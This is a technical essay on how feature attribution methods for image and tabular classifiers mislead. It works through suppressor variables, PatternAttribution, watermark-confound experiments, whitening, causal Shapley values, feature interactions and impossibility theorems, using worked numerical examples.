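| 0.5 | −2 | (−1.5, −2) | (−1.5, 2) | 0.5 |

Both signs flip between the two rows, although y and the output stay the same. Feature 2 is neither support nor counter-evidence, because ε carries no information about y, but its sign makes it look like counter-evidence in the first row and support in the second. Feature 1 gets a negative value in the second row even though its signal is positive.

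Both maps describe the model correctly. Setting feature 2 to zero moves the output from 0.5 to 2.5 in the first row and from 0.5 to −1.5 in the second, so its removal effects are −2 and 2, the same as its contributions. No other fixed baseline would give feature 2 a contribution of zero on every input, because the baseline value would have to equal ε, which changes from one input to the next.

The sign of a suppressor's weight depends on how the noise enters the features. If the distractor were ε·(1, −1), the best weights would be (1, 1), so feature 2's weight would be positive. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* that the size of the weight is just as uninformative. If feature 2 recorded the noise at a quarter of its strength, its weight would have to be −4, four times the informative feature's weight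 in magnitude.

They also describe a medical case. A blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between the sexes, and the disease is equally common in both. A model that knows the patient's sex can subtract the normal level for that sex and diagnose more accurately. A doctor who sees that the patient's sex influenced the prediction may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor. The background of a photograph can similarly reveal the lighting, which a network can use to correct the brightness of the object.

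### Filter and pattern

In 2014, Haufe and several co-workers in brain imaging separated two things that people tend to read off the same weights. The *filter* is the weight vector w, which tells you how to extract y from the features. The *pattern* is the direction in which the features change when y changes. You can compute it from covariances:

a = cov[x, y] / σ_y²,

where σ_y² is the variance of y. For a linear model with output wᵀx, you can use the output in place of y, which gives a = Σw / σ²_out, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features and σ²_out is the variance of the output.

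Suppose y has a variance of 1 and ε a variance of 4. The covariance matrix then has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying them by the filter (1, −1) gives 5 − 4 = 1 and 4 − 4 = 0, so the pattern is (1, 0). The suppressor has a pattern value of 0, although its weight is as large in magnitude as that of feature 1.

*PatternAttribution*, which Kindermans and colleagues built on this, estimates the signal as the pattern times the output and then multiplies it by the weights. In both rows of the table, the estimated signal is (1, 0) × 0.5 = (0.5, 0), and the map is also (0.5, 0). This amounts to giving each input its own baseline, the input minus the estimated signal, which is (2, 2) in the first row and (−2, −2) in the second. The model outputs 0 for both baselines, so the map is complete.

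The weights alone could not have produced this answer. The vector (0, −0.5) also gives an output of 0.5, and only the data rule it out as the signal. If it were the signal, the map would be (0, 0.5), which is complete but attributes the entire output to the suppressor.

The method's result depends on how well the model filters out the noise. Suppose training stops at the weights (1, −0.9), so that the output is y + 0.1ε. The output then covaries slightly with feature 2, and with the variances above, the pattern becomes about (1.35, 0.38). The method therefore attributes about −35% of the output to feature 2. A penalty on large weights could easily produce weights like these.

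In a deep network, PatternAttribution treats every unit as a small linear model of this kind. It estimates each unit's pattern mainly from the inputs that activate its ReLU, then replaces w in the backward pass with the elementwise product of w and that pattern. The pattern describes what varies with the unit's output, which may have little to do with the class.

Kindermans and colleagues estimated patterns for VGG-16 from half of the ImageNet training set. To test them, they subtracted the estimated signal ŝ from each unit's input and checked whether the remainder still predicted the unit's output:

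ρ = 1 − max_v corr(wᵀx, vᵀ(x − ŝ)).

A value of 1 means that no weighted sum of the remainder correlates with the output. On the 50,000 validation photographs, the weights did somewhat better than random directions in the first layer but hardly any better in the higher layers. The learned patterns did much better in every layer. This suggests that the weights of a real network, like those in the small example, serve in large part to cancel distractors.

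They also divided the photographs into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced up to 100 of them with their mean colour, starting with the highest-ranked. The probability of the predicted class fell much faster with PatternAttribution than with any other method. It fell only slightly faster with gradient × input than with a map based on the weights alone.

I don't think this second test is good evidence that the method finds informative features.

 

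In the second row of the table, the correct pattern map is (0.5, 0), so the test removes feature 1 first, and the output rises from 0.5 to 2. The plain products rank the suppressor first, and removing it lowers the output to −1.5. A removal test can therefore give a better score to the map that ranks the suppressor first than to the correct map.

*Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (Schwarzenberg and Castle, 2020) repeated the test on VGG-16 with more methods. PatternAttribution did about as well as Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly depend on the trained weights. The paper also showed a weakness in PatternAttribution by changing the small example so that the output stops rising once y exceeds 1. Beyond that point the gradient is zero, and PatternAttribution assigns zero to both features even though the output is 1. Integrated Gradients assigns a nonzero value to feature 1 there,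 but also to the suppressor.

Their hybrid averages the pattern-based gradients along the path from the baseline and multiplies them by the input. In a linear model, this equals Integrated Gradients times the pattern. For the two rows of the table, it gives (2.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). The suppressor now gets zero attribution, but the noise in feature 1 remains and still flips the sign of that feature's attribution.

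### Which methods credit suppressors

Wilming and colleagues turned the problem into a requirement, the statistical association property mentioned at the start. For a feature X_j and the true class Y, it reads

X_j is important ⇒ X_j and Y are not independent.

The property requires only that features with large values carry information about the class. A blank map therefore satisfies it, and so does a map that gives an informative feature the wrong sign. The property is a minimum requirement for reading a map as information about the class.

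*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* works out which methods meet it in a two-feature problem. The class is −1 or 1, feature 1 is the class plus noise, and feature 2 is noise only. The two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best possible classifier is linear, with weights

w₁ = α and w₂ = −α·c·s₁/s₂,

where α scales the weights to length 1. The suppressor's weight is nonzero whenever the noises are correlated. The table shows what the paper's formulas give for c = 0.8 and s₁ = s₂ = 1.

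| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.78 | −0.62 |
| Pixel flipping: rise in squared error without the feature | 1.12 | 0.39 |
| Permutation importance: rise in squared error after shuffling the feature | 2.34 | 0.78 |
| Partial dependence: average output for a given feature value | 0.78·x₁ | −0.62·x₂ |
| Pattern | positive | 0 |

Only the pattern meets the requirement. Pixel flipping tests a map by removing features, and it counts the suppressor as relevant because the classifier gets worse without it. So the tests researchers most often use to validate maps can't reveal this failure. Shapley values average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features. Haufe and colleagues note that whether these values meet the requirement may depend on how one defines the effect of a missing feature.

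Wilming and colleagues also tested attribution methods on synthetic images. Each image was a weighted sum of a signal pattern that depended on the class, a distractor pattern that didn't, and random correlated noise, so they knew which pixels were associated with the class. They trained linear classifiers and compared the maps from methods including LRP, PatternAttribution, SHAP, LIME and permutation importance with the known pixels. Most of the methods failed to distinguish informative pixels from suppressors. Because the classifiers were linear, this failure can't be due to the complexity of deep networks.

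### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In the best-known success story for attribution maps, Lapuschkin and co-workers reported in 2019 that LRP had highlighted a photographer's watermark in a classifier of horses and cars (recounted in *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026). They credited LRP with revealing that the classifier relied on the watermark, which was informative because it was more common in one class.

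Clark and colleagues tested whether the highlighting depends on that reliance. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs, varying which images had a watermark (a pale, translucent logo and text near the top). In the *confounded* version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the *balanced* version, half of each class had it, and in the third version no image did. They trained small convolutional networks on each version, with five random splits of the data and five random starts.

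The networks learned different things depending on their training data. Those trained on confounded data had an AUROC of 0.92 on similar test data but only 0.79 on balanced data, where the watermark no longer indicated a dog. Those trained on balanced data scored about 0.89 on all three test sets.

They then used five methods to compute maps for every test photograph, with and without the watermark. They took absolute values, averaged them over the colour channels, and divided the average inside the watermark by the average over the whole image. This ratio is the *relative importance of the watermark*. A value of 1 means that watermark pixels get the same value, on average, as other pixels. The table gives the averages for cat photographs.

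| Method | Trained on confounded data | Trained on balanced data | Trained without watermarks | Same photographs, watermark absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06–1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.03–1.17 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.03–1.16 |
| ε-LRP | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.08–1.19 |
| αβ-LRP | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 0.99–1.13 |
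| Edge filter, no network | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |

The watermark stood out in every case, most of all for networks that had never seen one in training. Its presence explained 45% to 67% of the variance in relative importance, depending on the method, but the difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2% to 3%. That difference was statistically significant and always in the expected direction.

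The 3% figure slightly understates the effect, because the total variance includes the large difference between images with and without a watermark. Among watermarked cat photographs alone, the reported means and standard errors imply that the training data explain roughly 11% of the variance for Integrated Gradients and 19% for αβ-LRP. If the values are roughly normally distributed, someone who used the relative importance in one of these maps to guess whether the network had learned the shortcut would still be right only about 64% of the time with Integrated Gradients and 69% with αβ-LRP.

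### Inverted colours and changed lightness

To find out what the maps depended on, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour encoding, so that 1 stood for dark and 0 for light. The pictures looked the same, and the networks classified them about as well as before. For Gradient SHAP and ε-LRP, adding the watermark now lowered the relative importance of its pixels. Integrated Gradients showed the same drop for networks trained on confounded or balanced data and no visible change for the others. For Deconvolution and αβ-LRP, adding the watermark still raised the relative importance of its pixels.

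They take this as a sign that most of the methods respond mainly to raw pixel values, while αβ-LRP and Deconvolution respond more to edges. The re-encoding arithmetic from the section on baselines explains much of the drop. In the inverted encoding, zero stands for white, so the pixels of a pale watermark are close to the baseline and get small products. A correct contribution map with a white baseline should therefore show such a drop. The drop still matters to anyone looking for shortcuts, because changing the file format can make a watermark the network relies on fade from the map.

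A second study used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, with colours stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The AUROC of networks trained on confounded data fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when they were tested on balanced data, so they had learned to use lightness.

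The share of importance on the lightness channel nevertheless depended mainly on the test picture. It rose for brightened pictures and fell for darkened ones, whatever the network had learned. But if a network uses darkness as evidence for "animal", lightness should get more importance in a dark picture. The exception was deconvolution, which gave lightness more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for networks trained on confounded data. A user looking for shortcuts would want this behavior.

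Clark and colleagues used one type of network in each study, kept each method's default settings, and didn't control the information in the animals themselves. A cat's face may have received as much importance as the watermark, or more. But a region with twice the average importance would still catch most people's attention.

With the same settings as the 2019 study, αβ-LRP highlighted a watermark whether or not it carried information about the class. The classifier of horses and cars may well have relied on its watermark, but the highlighting was only weak evidence that it did. The stronger evidence is that the watermark was more common in one class than in the other, which you can check by counting. The map was useful because it drew attention to the watermark.

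### Describing the model instead of the data

The usual reply is that an attribution map should describe the model, and the model does use suppressors. This is right in the two-feature example, where the output depends on feature 2. A map that leaves out this dependence would mislead anyone who wants to know what happens if the sensor for feature 2 breaks. Gradient × input was never meant to satisfy the statistical association property.

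Haufe and colleagues argue that an attribution method can't identify confounders if it can't distinguish them from suppressors, since a confounder must at least be associated with the class. The distinction also affects what you should do about the feature. If a watermark is a confounder that the network relies on as a shortcut, you should probably retrain the network. If the watermark is a suppressor, and the network uses its pixels only to subtract it from the animal underneath, preventing the network from using those pixels may make it less accurate.

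It is less clear whether the reply also covers the watermark experiment. If maps describe models, networks that behave differently should get different maps. Confounded and balanced training produced very different behaviour but similar relative importance. You could answer that the balanced networks also used the watermark, as a suppressor. That would explain two of the three columns in the table.

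It doesn't explain why the networks trained without watermarks, which couldn't have learned either use, gave the watermark the most importance. But the watermark did disturb these networks, lowering their AUROC from 0.90 on clean photographs to 0.87 on balanced and 0.85 on confounded ones. A bright, unfamiliar shape can produce large activations in a network that never learned to use it, and a correct map of contributions would show them. So the maps may show how a network responds to a particular picture without showing what it learned in training. Clark and colleagues go further and conclude that the attributions are largely independent of the model.

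Their measure can't settle this, because they took absolute values before averaging. Suppose four watermark pixels contribute +5, +5, −5 and −5 to the "dog" score in one network and +5 each in another. The watermark has no net effect in the first network and a strong one in the second, but the average absolute value is 5 in both. You would expect this difference in net effect between a network that cancels a watermark and one that uses it as a shortcut. In the randomization tests, absolute values depended mostly on the image, while signs depended on the weights, so the experiment tested the part of the map least likely to reflect training.

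A signed version of the test would be easy to run, since every test photograph exists with and without the watermark. You could compute Integrated Gradients for the "dog" logit minus the "cat" logit, with the clean copy as the baseline. Pixels outside the watermark are the same in both copies and get zero, so the map's total is exactly the watermark's effect on the logit difference. This total should be clearly positive for networks trained on confounded data and close to zero on average for those trained on balanced data. The existing watermark results count heavily against using unsigned maps to find shortcuts, but they leave signed maps largely untested.

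Even a good result would show only that the map reflects the network's reliance on the watermark. In the two-feature example, the signs describe the model correctly, but feature 2 has no association with y.

### Whitening the data

Suppressors exist because features share noise, so one idea is to remove the correlations between features before training, which is called *whitening*. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) tests five whitening transformations with 16 attribution methods. The images were 8 by 8 pixels and contained a T or L shape made of four blocks, on a background of random noise. Smoothing the background made neighbouring pixels correlated, which turned some background pixels into suppressors.

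Smoothing the noise lowered the maps' precision, the share of their highest-ranked pixels that lay on the figures. Three of the five transformations, all based on similar matrix decompositions, brought average precision nearly back to its level with unsmoothed noise. The improvement varied between attribution methods and networks. The other two transformations, Cholesky whitening and partial regression, helped less.

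The methods ranked differently in theory. In the two-feature problem, the three transformations that worked best on images all left the suppressor with a nonzero weight, and only partial regression brought it to zero. Partial regression replaces each feature with what is left after predicting it from the others. Clark and colleagues note that its success doesn't carry over to more than two dimensions, and they conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection.

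Partial regression also changes what each value in the map describes. In the example by Kindermans and colleagues, with the same variances as before, it turns feature 1 into y and feature 2 into 0.2ε − 0.8y. The best weights are now (1, 0), so the map looks right. But the new feature 2 contains y, so it is no longer a pure suppressor. The value at position 2 describes this mixture, and drawing it at the original pixel's place can mislead.

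Whitening also requires training a new network on the transformed data, so it can't be used to explain an existing network. For colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the full covariance matrix would have almost 23 billion entries. Since the precision measure ranks pixels by absolute value, the experiment doesn't test whether whitening improves the signs.

### Adding causal knowledge

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that data alone can't solve the problem, and that you need to know what causes what. They illustrate this with a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Her glucose reading is

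G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if she has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise. In this example 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no influence on who does.

Suppose the reading is 125. If she ate 20 grams of carbohydrate, the probability of diabetes is about 96%. If she ate 100 grams, it is far below 1%, because breakfast explains the reading. Ordinary Shapley values average over situations in which the reading is known, so a large breakfast gets a negative value, as if it protected against diabetes.

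The modified version, *causal context Shapley*, changes how the other features enter the calculation. It replaces observing them with setting them by intervention:

I(X_j) = E[Y | X_j, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

S is the set of other features, and do(S) means fixing their values from outside. If you set the display of the glucose meter to 125 by hand, neither the reading nor breakfast carries any information about diabetes, so breakfast gets zero. Breakfast still helps to interpret a real glucose reading, but glucose gets the credit for that. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets zero if every path between it and the class in the causal graph is blocked, including any path through a common cause. This gives the statistical association property under a standard assumption about the graph.

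In another synthetic example, ordinary Shapley values gave a high body mass index a negative relevance for diabetes, while causal Shapley values gave it a positive one. So the correction can reverse a sign as well as remove a false value.

For image classifiers, this argument is so far theoretical. Martin and Haufe did not apply their method to images. It needs a known causal graph, and the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature. A pixel also has no fixed meaning in such a graph, because the same position may show an ear in one photograph and grass in another. Their formula includes the true class Y but no classifier, so it describes how features relate to the class, not how a particular network uses them.

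### Checking the association separately

For now, it is more practical to measure use and informativeness separately and compare them. You can use the removal effect to check whether the network uses a region, and the dataset alone to check whether the region's content is associated with the class.

| | Associated with the class | Not associated with the class |
|---|---|---|
| Network uses it | Real evidence or a shortcut | Suppressor, or an accidental response |
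| Network doesn't use it | Information the network ignores | Irrelevant to both |

In aligned images, such as centred digits, you can test each pixel's association with the class. In ordinary photographs, it is better to identify what the map highlights, such as a watermark or a patch of snow, and count how often it occurs in each class. To distinguish real evidence from a shortcut, you also need to know how the pictures came about.

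This check can also miss features that are informative only together. Martin and Haufe give the example of a class that is the product of two independent features. Together the features determine the class, but neither is informative alone. They print the feature values as 0 and 1, but the example works only with −1 and 1.

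## What one number per feature cannot express

Just as some features are informative only together, the effect of one pixel on the model's output can depend on another pixel. A signed map gives each pixel a single number, and two very small networks show what this leaves out.

### AND and OR

Suppose an image has two pixels, each either black (0) or white (1). One ReLU is enough to compute the logical functions AND and OR:

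AND = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and OR = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

AND scores 1 only if both pixels are white, and OR scores 1 if at least one is. Both networks give the all-white image a score of 1 and the black baseline a score of 0. Their maps for the white image are as follows.

| Question | Method | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far does the score fall if this pixel alone turns black? | Occlusion | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
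| How far does the score rise if this pixel alone turns white in a black image? | Occlusion in reverse | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| How do the pixels share the total change of 1? | Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Integrated Gradients brightens both pixels together. The ReLU in AND is on for the second half of the path and the one in OR for the first half, so the average slope for each pixel is 0.5 in both networks. Any other complete method that treats the two pixels alike also gives each pixel 0.5, because it has to split a total of 1 equally.

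Occlusion is the right method for finding out whether removing a single pixel changes the score. Removing either pixel lowers the score for AND but not for OR, so occlusion gives both of OR's pixels a value of zero. Those pixels still matter, because removing both takes the score from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients credits both pixels, but its map doesn't show whether one of them would have been enough.

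The same thing can happen with counter-evidence. If either of two marks is enough to rule out a class, the score is ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which is 1 when neither mark is present and 0 otherwise. When both are present, removing one leaves the score at 0, so occlusion assigns each mark zero, while Integrated Gradients assigns each −0.5. A region with negative attribution may therefore be counter-evidence even if removing it alone doesn't change the score, because a second region can also rule out the class.

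Exclusive or (XOR), which scores 1 if exactly one pixel is white, is even harder to express with one number per pixel. The white image and the black baseline both score 0, so Integrated Gradients gives (0, 0), the same map as for a network that ignores both pixels. Yet blacking out just one pixel of the white image raises the score to 1.

### Too few numbers for the removal effects

These examples show why the methods that Ancona and colleagues compare can satisfy Sensitivity-n for every group size only if the model behaves linearly. The proof of this result, their Proposition 4, uses two features whose joint removal effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Matching the single removals fixes both attributions, so their sum is wrong for the pair. In AND, the single removals require the map (1, 1), but the pair requires a total of 1. In OR, the single removals require (0, 0),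 but the pair again requires a total of 1. No map with one number per feature can meet both requirements, however it is computed.

The proof assumes that every nonlinear model contains such a pair, which isn't quite true. For S = x₁² + x₂² and a zero baseline, occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give (x₁², x₂²), and these values predict every removal effect exactly. Gradient × input gives twice these values. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients fail because of interactions between features, not because the score is nonlinear in each feature separately.

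Ancona and colleagues explain the result as a lack of degrees of freedom. There are 15 ways to remove one or more of four pixels, but a map has only four numbers to predict all 15 effects. Each additional pixel adds one number to the map and roughly doubles the number of possible removals.

### Networks trained on logical tasks

Schwenke and Atzmueller, whose treatment of negative values is discussed in the section on display, tested what happens when networks learn such functions. They built 21 datasets from AND, OR and XOR gates, mostly with two or three inputs each, and combined the gates' outputs with a further gate. Because the tasks are small, they could generate every possible input and work out which inputs are needed for each answer.

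They trained small transformers and convolutional networks, and based their main results on the roughly 75% that classified every example correctly. Their main measure is the share of examples in which a needed input scores lower than at least one input that never affects the answer. The figures below give both classes equal weight.

| Method | Examples with a needed input ranked too low |
|---|---|
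| Integrated Gradients | 26% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 28% |
| DeepLIFT | 32% |
| Feature permutation | 35% |
| KernelSHAP | 45% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% |

The other eight methods fell between 32% and 53%. No method was fully reliable on any type of task, and all of them did poorly on XOR. Many also did worse when the answer depended on every input, as it does when an AND is true, than when one input was enough. Grad-CAM instead did worse when inputs were redundant.

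In a second test, they masked every input that scored no higher than the top-scoring irrelevant input and retrained the network on the rest. Its accuracy differed from what the truth tables allow when the masked inputs are unknown by an average of 22 percentage points for Integrated Gradients and 54 for Grad-CAM++. Allowing for informed guesses about the masked inputs reduced the differences to between 4 and 21 points. The retrained networks apparently used the pattern of masks to help predict the class. A map can therefore contain information about the class in the pattern of its scores even when it ranks the needed inputs too low.

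Not all of these failures are errors in the attribution methods. As Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge, a network can classify every example correctly even if an irrelevant input slightly changes its score, and a correct map would show that effect. The input coding may also matter, since most datasets used −1 for false and 1 for true, so a zero baseline would represent neither.

They suggest that recognizing objects in photographs mostly requires AND and OR, because an object's parts must occur together but can appear in many places. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP ranked first and second on the tasks that combined these two gates, which might explain why such maps often seem to work on photographs. This is a conjecture, and image classifiers also need exclusions, as shown by the unit that responds to bananas but must not respond to a duck's bill.

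### An impossibility theorem

The two-pixel examples remove features. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, also consider smaller changes, such as increasing a feature slightly from its present value. They prove that using a complete and linear attribution method to predict whether the score will rise or fall can be no better than guessing.

"Linear" here describes the method. If a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature must get the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear in this sense. The theorem also needs two conditions:

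- The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of values you are asking about. A black baseline does for any pixel that isn't nearly black.
- The possible models must include functions that behave in any way you like within that range and continue as straight pieces outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

If you try to tell two behaviours apart, such as rising and falling, from the map alone, then by the theorem your worst-case success rates on the two kinds of model add up to at most 1. You could achieve the same by tossing a coin.

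One feature is enough to see why. Let its value be 1 and its baseline 0, and compare two models:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 1.5·ReLU(x) − 2.5·ReLU(x − 0.8).

Both f and g are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. But near the input, f rises with a slope of 1, while g peaks at 1.2 at x = 0.8 and then falls with a slope of −1. If we change f's value at the baseline to 4 and leave f unchanged near the input, the score still rises near the input, but the attribution becomes 1 − 4 = −3. For an input with many features, the proof uses models that depend on only one of them, and linearity reduces these to the one-feature case.

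A positive value in such a map therefore doesn't imply that brightening the pixel would raise the score, and a value of zero doesn't imply that the score would stay the same. A feature's contribution doesn't determine the score's sensitivity to it. In the one-feature example, the attribution of 1 is still exactly how much the score would drop if the feature were replaced with its baseline. The theorem is about sensitivity, but AND and OR show that the maps can also misstate the effect of removing a feature when features interact.

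### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that a rich enough class contains misleading models, but not that training usually finds them. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which all the usual methods work. It also doesn't apply to ReLU networks without biases, because they can't produce a function like g. There, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline equals gradient × input, so you can recover the gradient by dividing each attribution by its pixel's brightness, unless the pixel is black. For very small changes to the input of any differentiable model, the plain gradient describes how the output responds, while complete and linear methods can still fail.

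Bilodeau and colleagues also tried to show that failures are common. They consider the models axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and conclude that the attribution has the opposite sign to the local slope in 25% to 50% of them. Their printed conditions seem incomplete, because with n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.8, which they permit, the signs disagree in only about 2% of models. The range does hold if the baseline values average zero.

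Their experiments are more relevant to practice. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then tested whether the attributions could be used to predict which direction of change would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did clearly better than guessing on images.

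The poor result for gradients on images is surprising. A gradient must give the right direction if the change is small enough, yet Bilodeau and colleagues report similar results for changes of only 1%. They tested ten sampled pixels per image. If most single pixels hardly affect the output, the test may largely measure noise, so it is weaker evidence about whole regions.

Their advice is to define the question precisely and test the model's behaviour directly. To find out whether a feature matters within a certain range, you can try n random values and see whether the output changes. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, they give the chance of detecting an effect of size ε within a distance δ as

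1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a chance of about 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary independently, and for a watermark of ten pixels the estimate is about 20,000. But if you only want to know what happens when the whole watermark fades, you can vary its opacity as a single feature, and a few trials may again be enough.

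### Shapley values and logical relevance

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that Shapley values, which take every combination of features into account, can still rank a logically irrelevant feature above the relevant ones.

To compute a Shapley value, you first need a *characteristic function*, which assigns a value φ(G) to every set of features G. In the version they criticize, φ(G) is the model's average output when the features in G keep their present values and the others vary freely. Feature i's effect in the context of G is φ(G with i) − φ(G), and its Shapley value is the weighted average of these effects:

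Sv(i) = Σ_G [|G|!·(m − |G| − 1)!/m!]·[φ(G with i) − φ(G)].

Here m is the number of features, |G| is the size of G, and the sum covers every set that doesn't contain i.

Their example has four features that are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. If features 2, 3 and 4 stay at 0, the output remains 0 whatever the value of feature 1. If any of those three can change, the output can become 1. So {2, 3, 4} is the only minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, and feature 1 is irrelevant.

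The calculation for feature 1 goes as follows.

| Features already fixed | Average output | Average after also fixing feature 1 | Effect | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| One of 2, 3, 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Two of 2, 3, 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All of 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

Feature 1 gets 11/64, or about 0.172. Features 2, 3 and 4 get about −0.120 each, so the irrelevant feature has the largest value. This happens even without averaging. With a single baseline of (1, 1, 1, 1), the Shapley values are 0.25 for feature 1 and about −0.083 for each of the others.

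Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four features. In 61.7% of them, at least one input gave an irrelevant feature a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature had the largest absolute value for at least one input. Counting by function makes this look more common than it is, because each function has 16 inputs and one is enough for the function to count. Their totals correspond to about 10% and 0.16% of all inputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* extends the argument to functions with more features.

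### Replies to the argument

One could reply that the two measures capture different things. Feature 1 does affect the output for other inputs, since changing it from 0 to 1 at (0, 1, 0, 0) changes the output from 1 to 0. Its Shapley value correctly reflects that the model outputs 1 more often when feature 1 is 0.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this objection. A feature that is essential to a prediction can get a Shapley value of zero, while another can get the largest value even though it is not part of any explanation or any minimal change that would alter the prediction. The paper also cites claims made in favor of Shapley values, such as the claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero.

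The formal axiom gives zero to a feature that makes no difference in any combination of features. Feature 1 does make a difference in some combination, so the example doesn't violate the axiom. But a user who reads "no influence on the prediction" will probably think of the prediction at hand, and on that reading the large value for feature 1 is misleading.

Another reply is to keep Shapley's formula and change the characteristic function. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the choice of characteristic function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes several alternatives, including one that gives a set of features the value 1 if fixing them guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is logically irrelevant, and the scores in the four-feature example become (0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

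This solution can't give any feature a negative score, because fixing more features can never undo a guarantee. The scores therefore can't show counter-evidence, which is a serious drawback for a signed map. It is also hard to work out which sets guarantee a deep network's prediction. And the new scores for the white two-pixel image are (0.5, 0.5) for both AND and OR, so they still don't show whether one pixel would have been enough.

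### Scores for pairs of features

To separate AND from OR, you can add a score for the pair. With S₁₂ for the score of the intact image, S₁ and S₂ for the scores when only that pixel remains, and S₀ for the baseline's score, the *interaction* is

I₁₂ = S₁₂ − S₁ − S₂ + S₀.

| Function | Effect of adding pixel 1 alone | Effect of adding pixel 2 alone | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
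| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

These three numbers determine the score for every combination of black and white pixels. A positive interaction means the pair adds more to the score than the two pixels do separately, and a negative one means it adds less. The interaction for OR is −1 because the two pixels are redundant, so a negative interaction isn't necessarily counter-evidence.

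The number of pairs to score rises quickly with the number of features. An MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion. Dividing the image into 100 regions leaves 4,950 pairs, which is manageable, but there are also 161,700 groups of three. Schwenke and Atzmueller point out that explaining an XOR of n inputs requires scores for groups of n. Pair scores are also hard to draw, because a heatmap has only one place for each pixel.

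Their experiments give limited support for scoring pairs. They averaged each method's scores over many examples and used the averages as weights in a simple classifier. Depending on the method, this classifier matched the network's predictions in 50% to 69% of cases with scores for single inputs, and in 58% to 76% with scores for pairs. All 14 methods improved with pairs.

But ten of these methods don't produce pair scores, so Schwenke and Atzmueller filled the table of pairs by copying the single scores. The improvement for those methods must come from recording which input values occur together. SHAP-IQ, which estimates interactions directly, reached only 61% and came eleventh.

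If an argument depends on only a few regions, you can avoid most of the computation by measuring just those. Three regions can be kept or removed in eight combinations, so eight forward passes give every removal effect and interaction among them, for the fill used and with the rest of the image unchanged.
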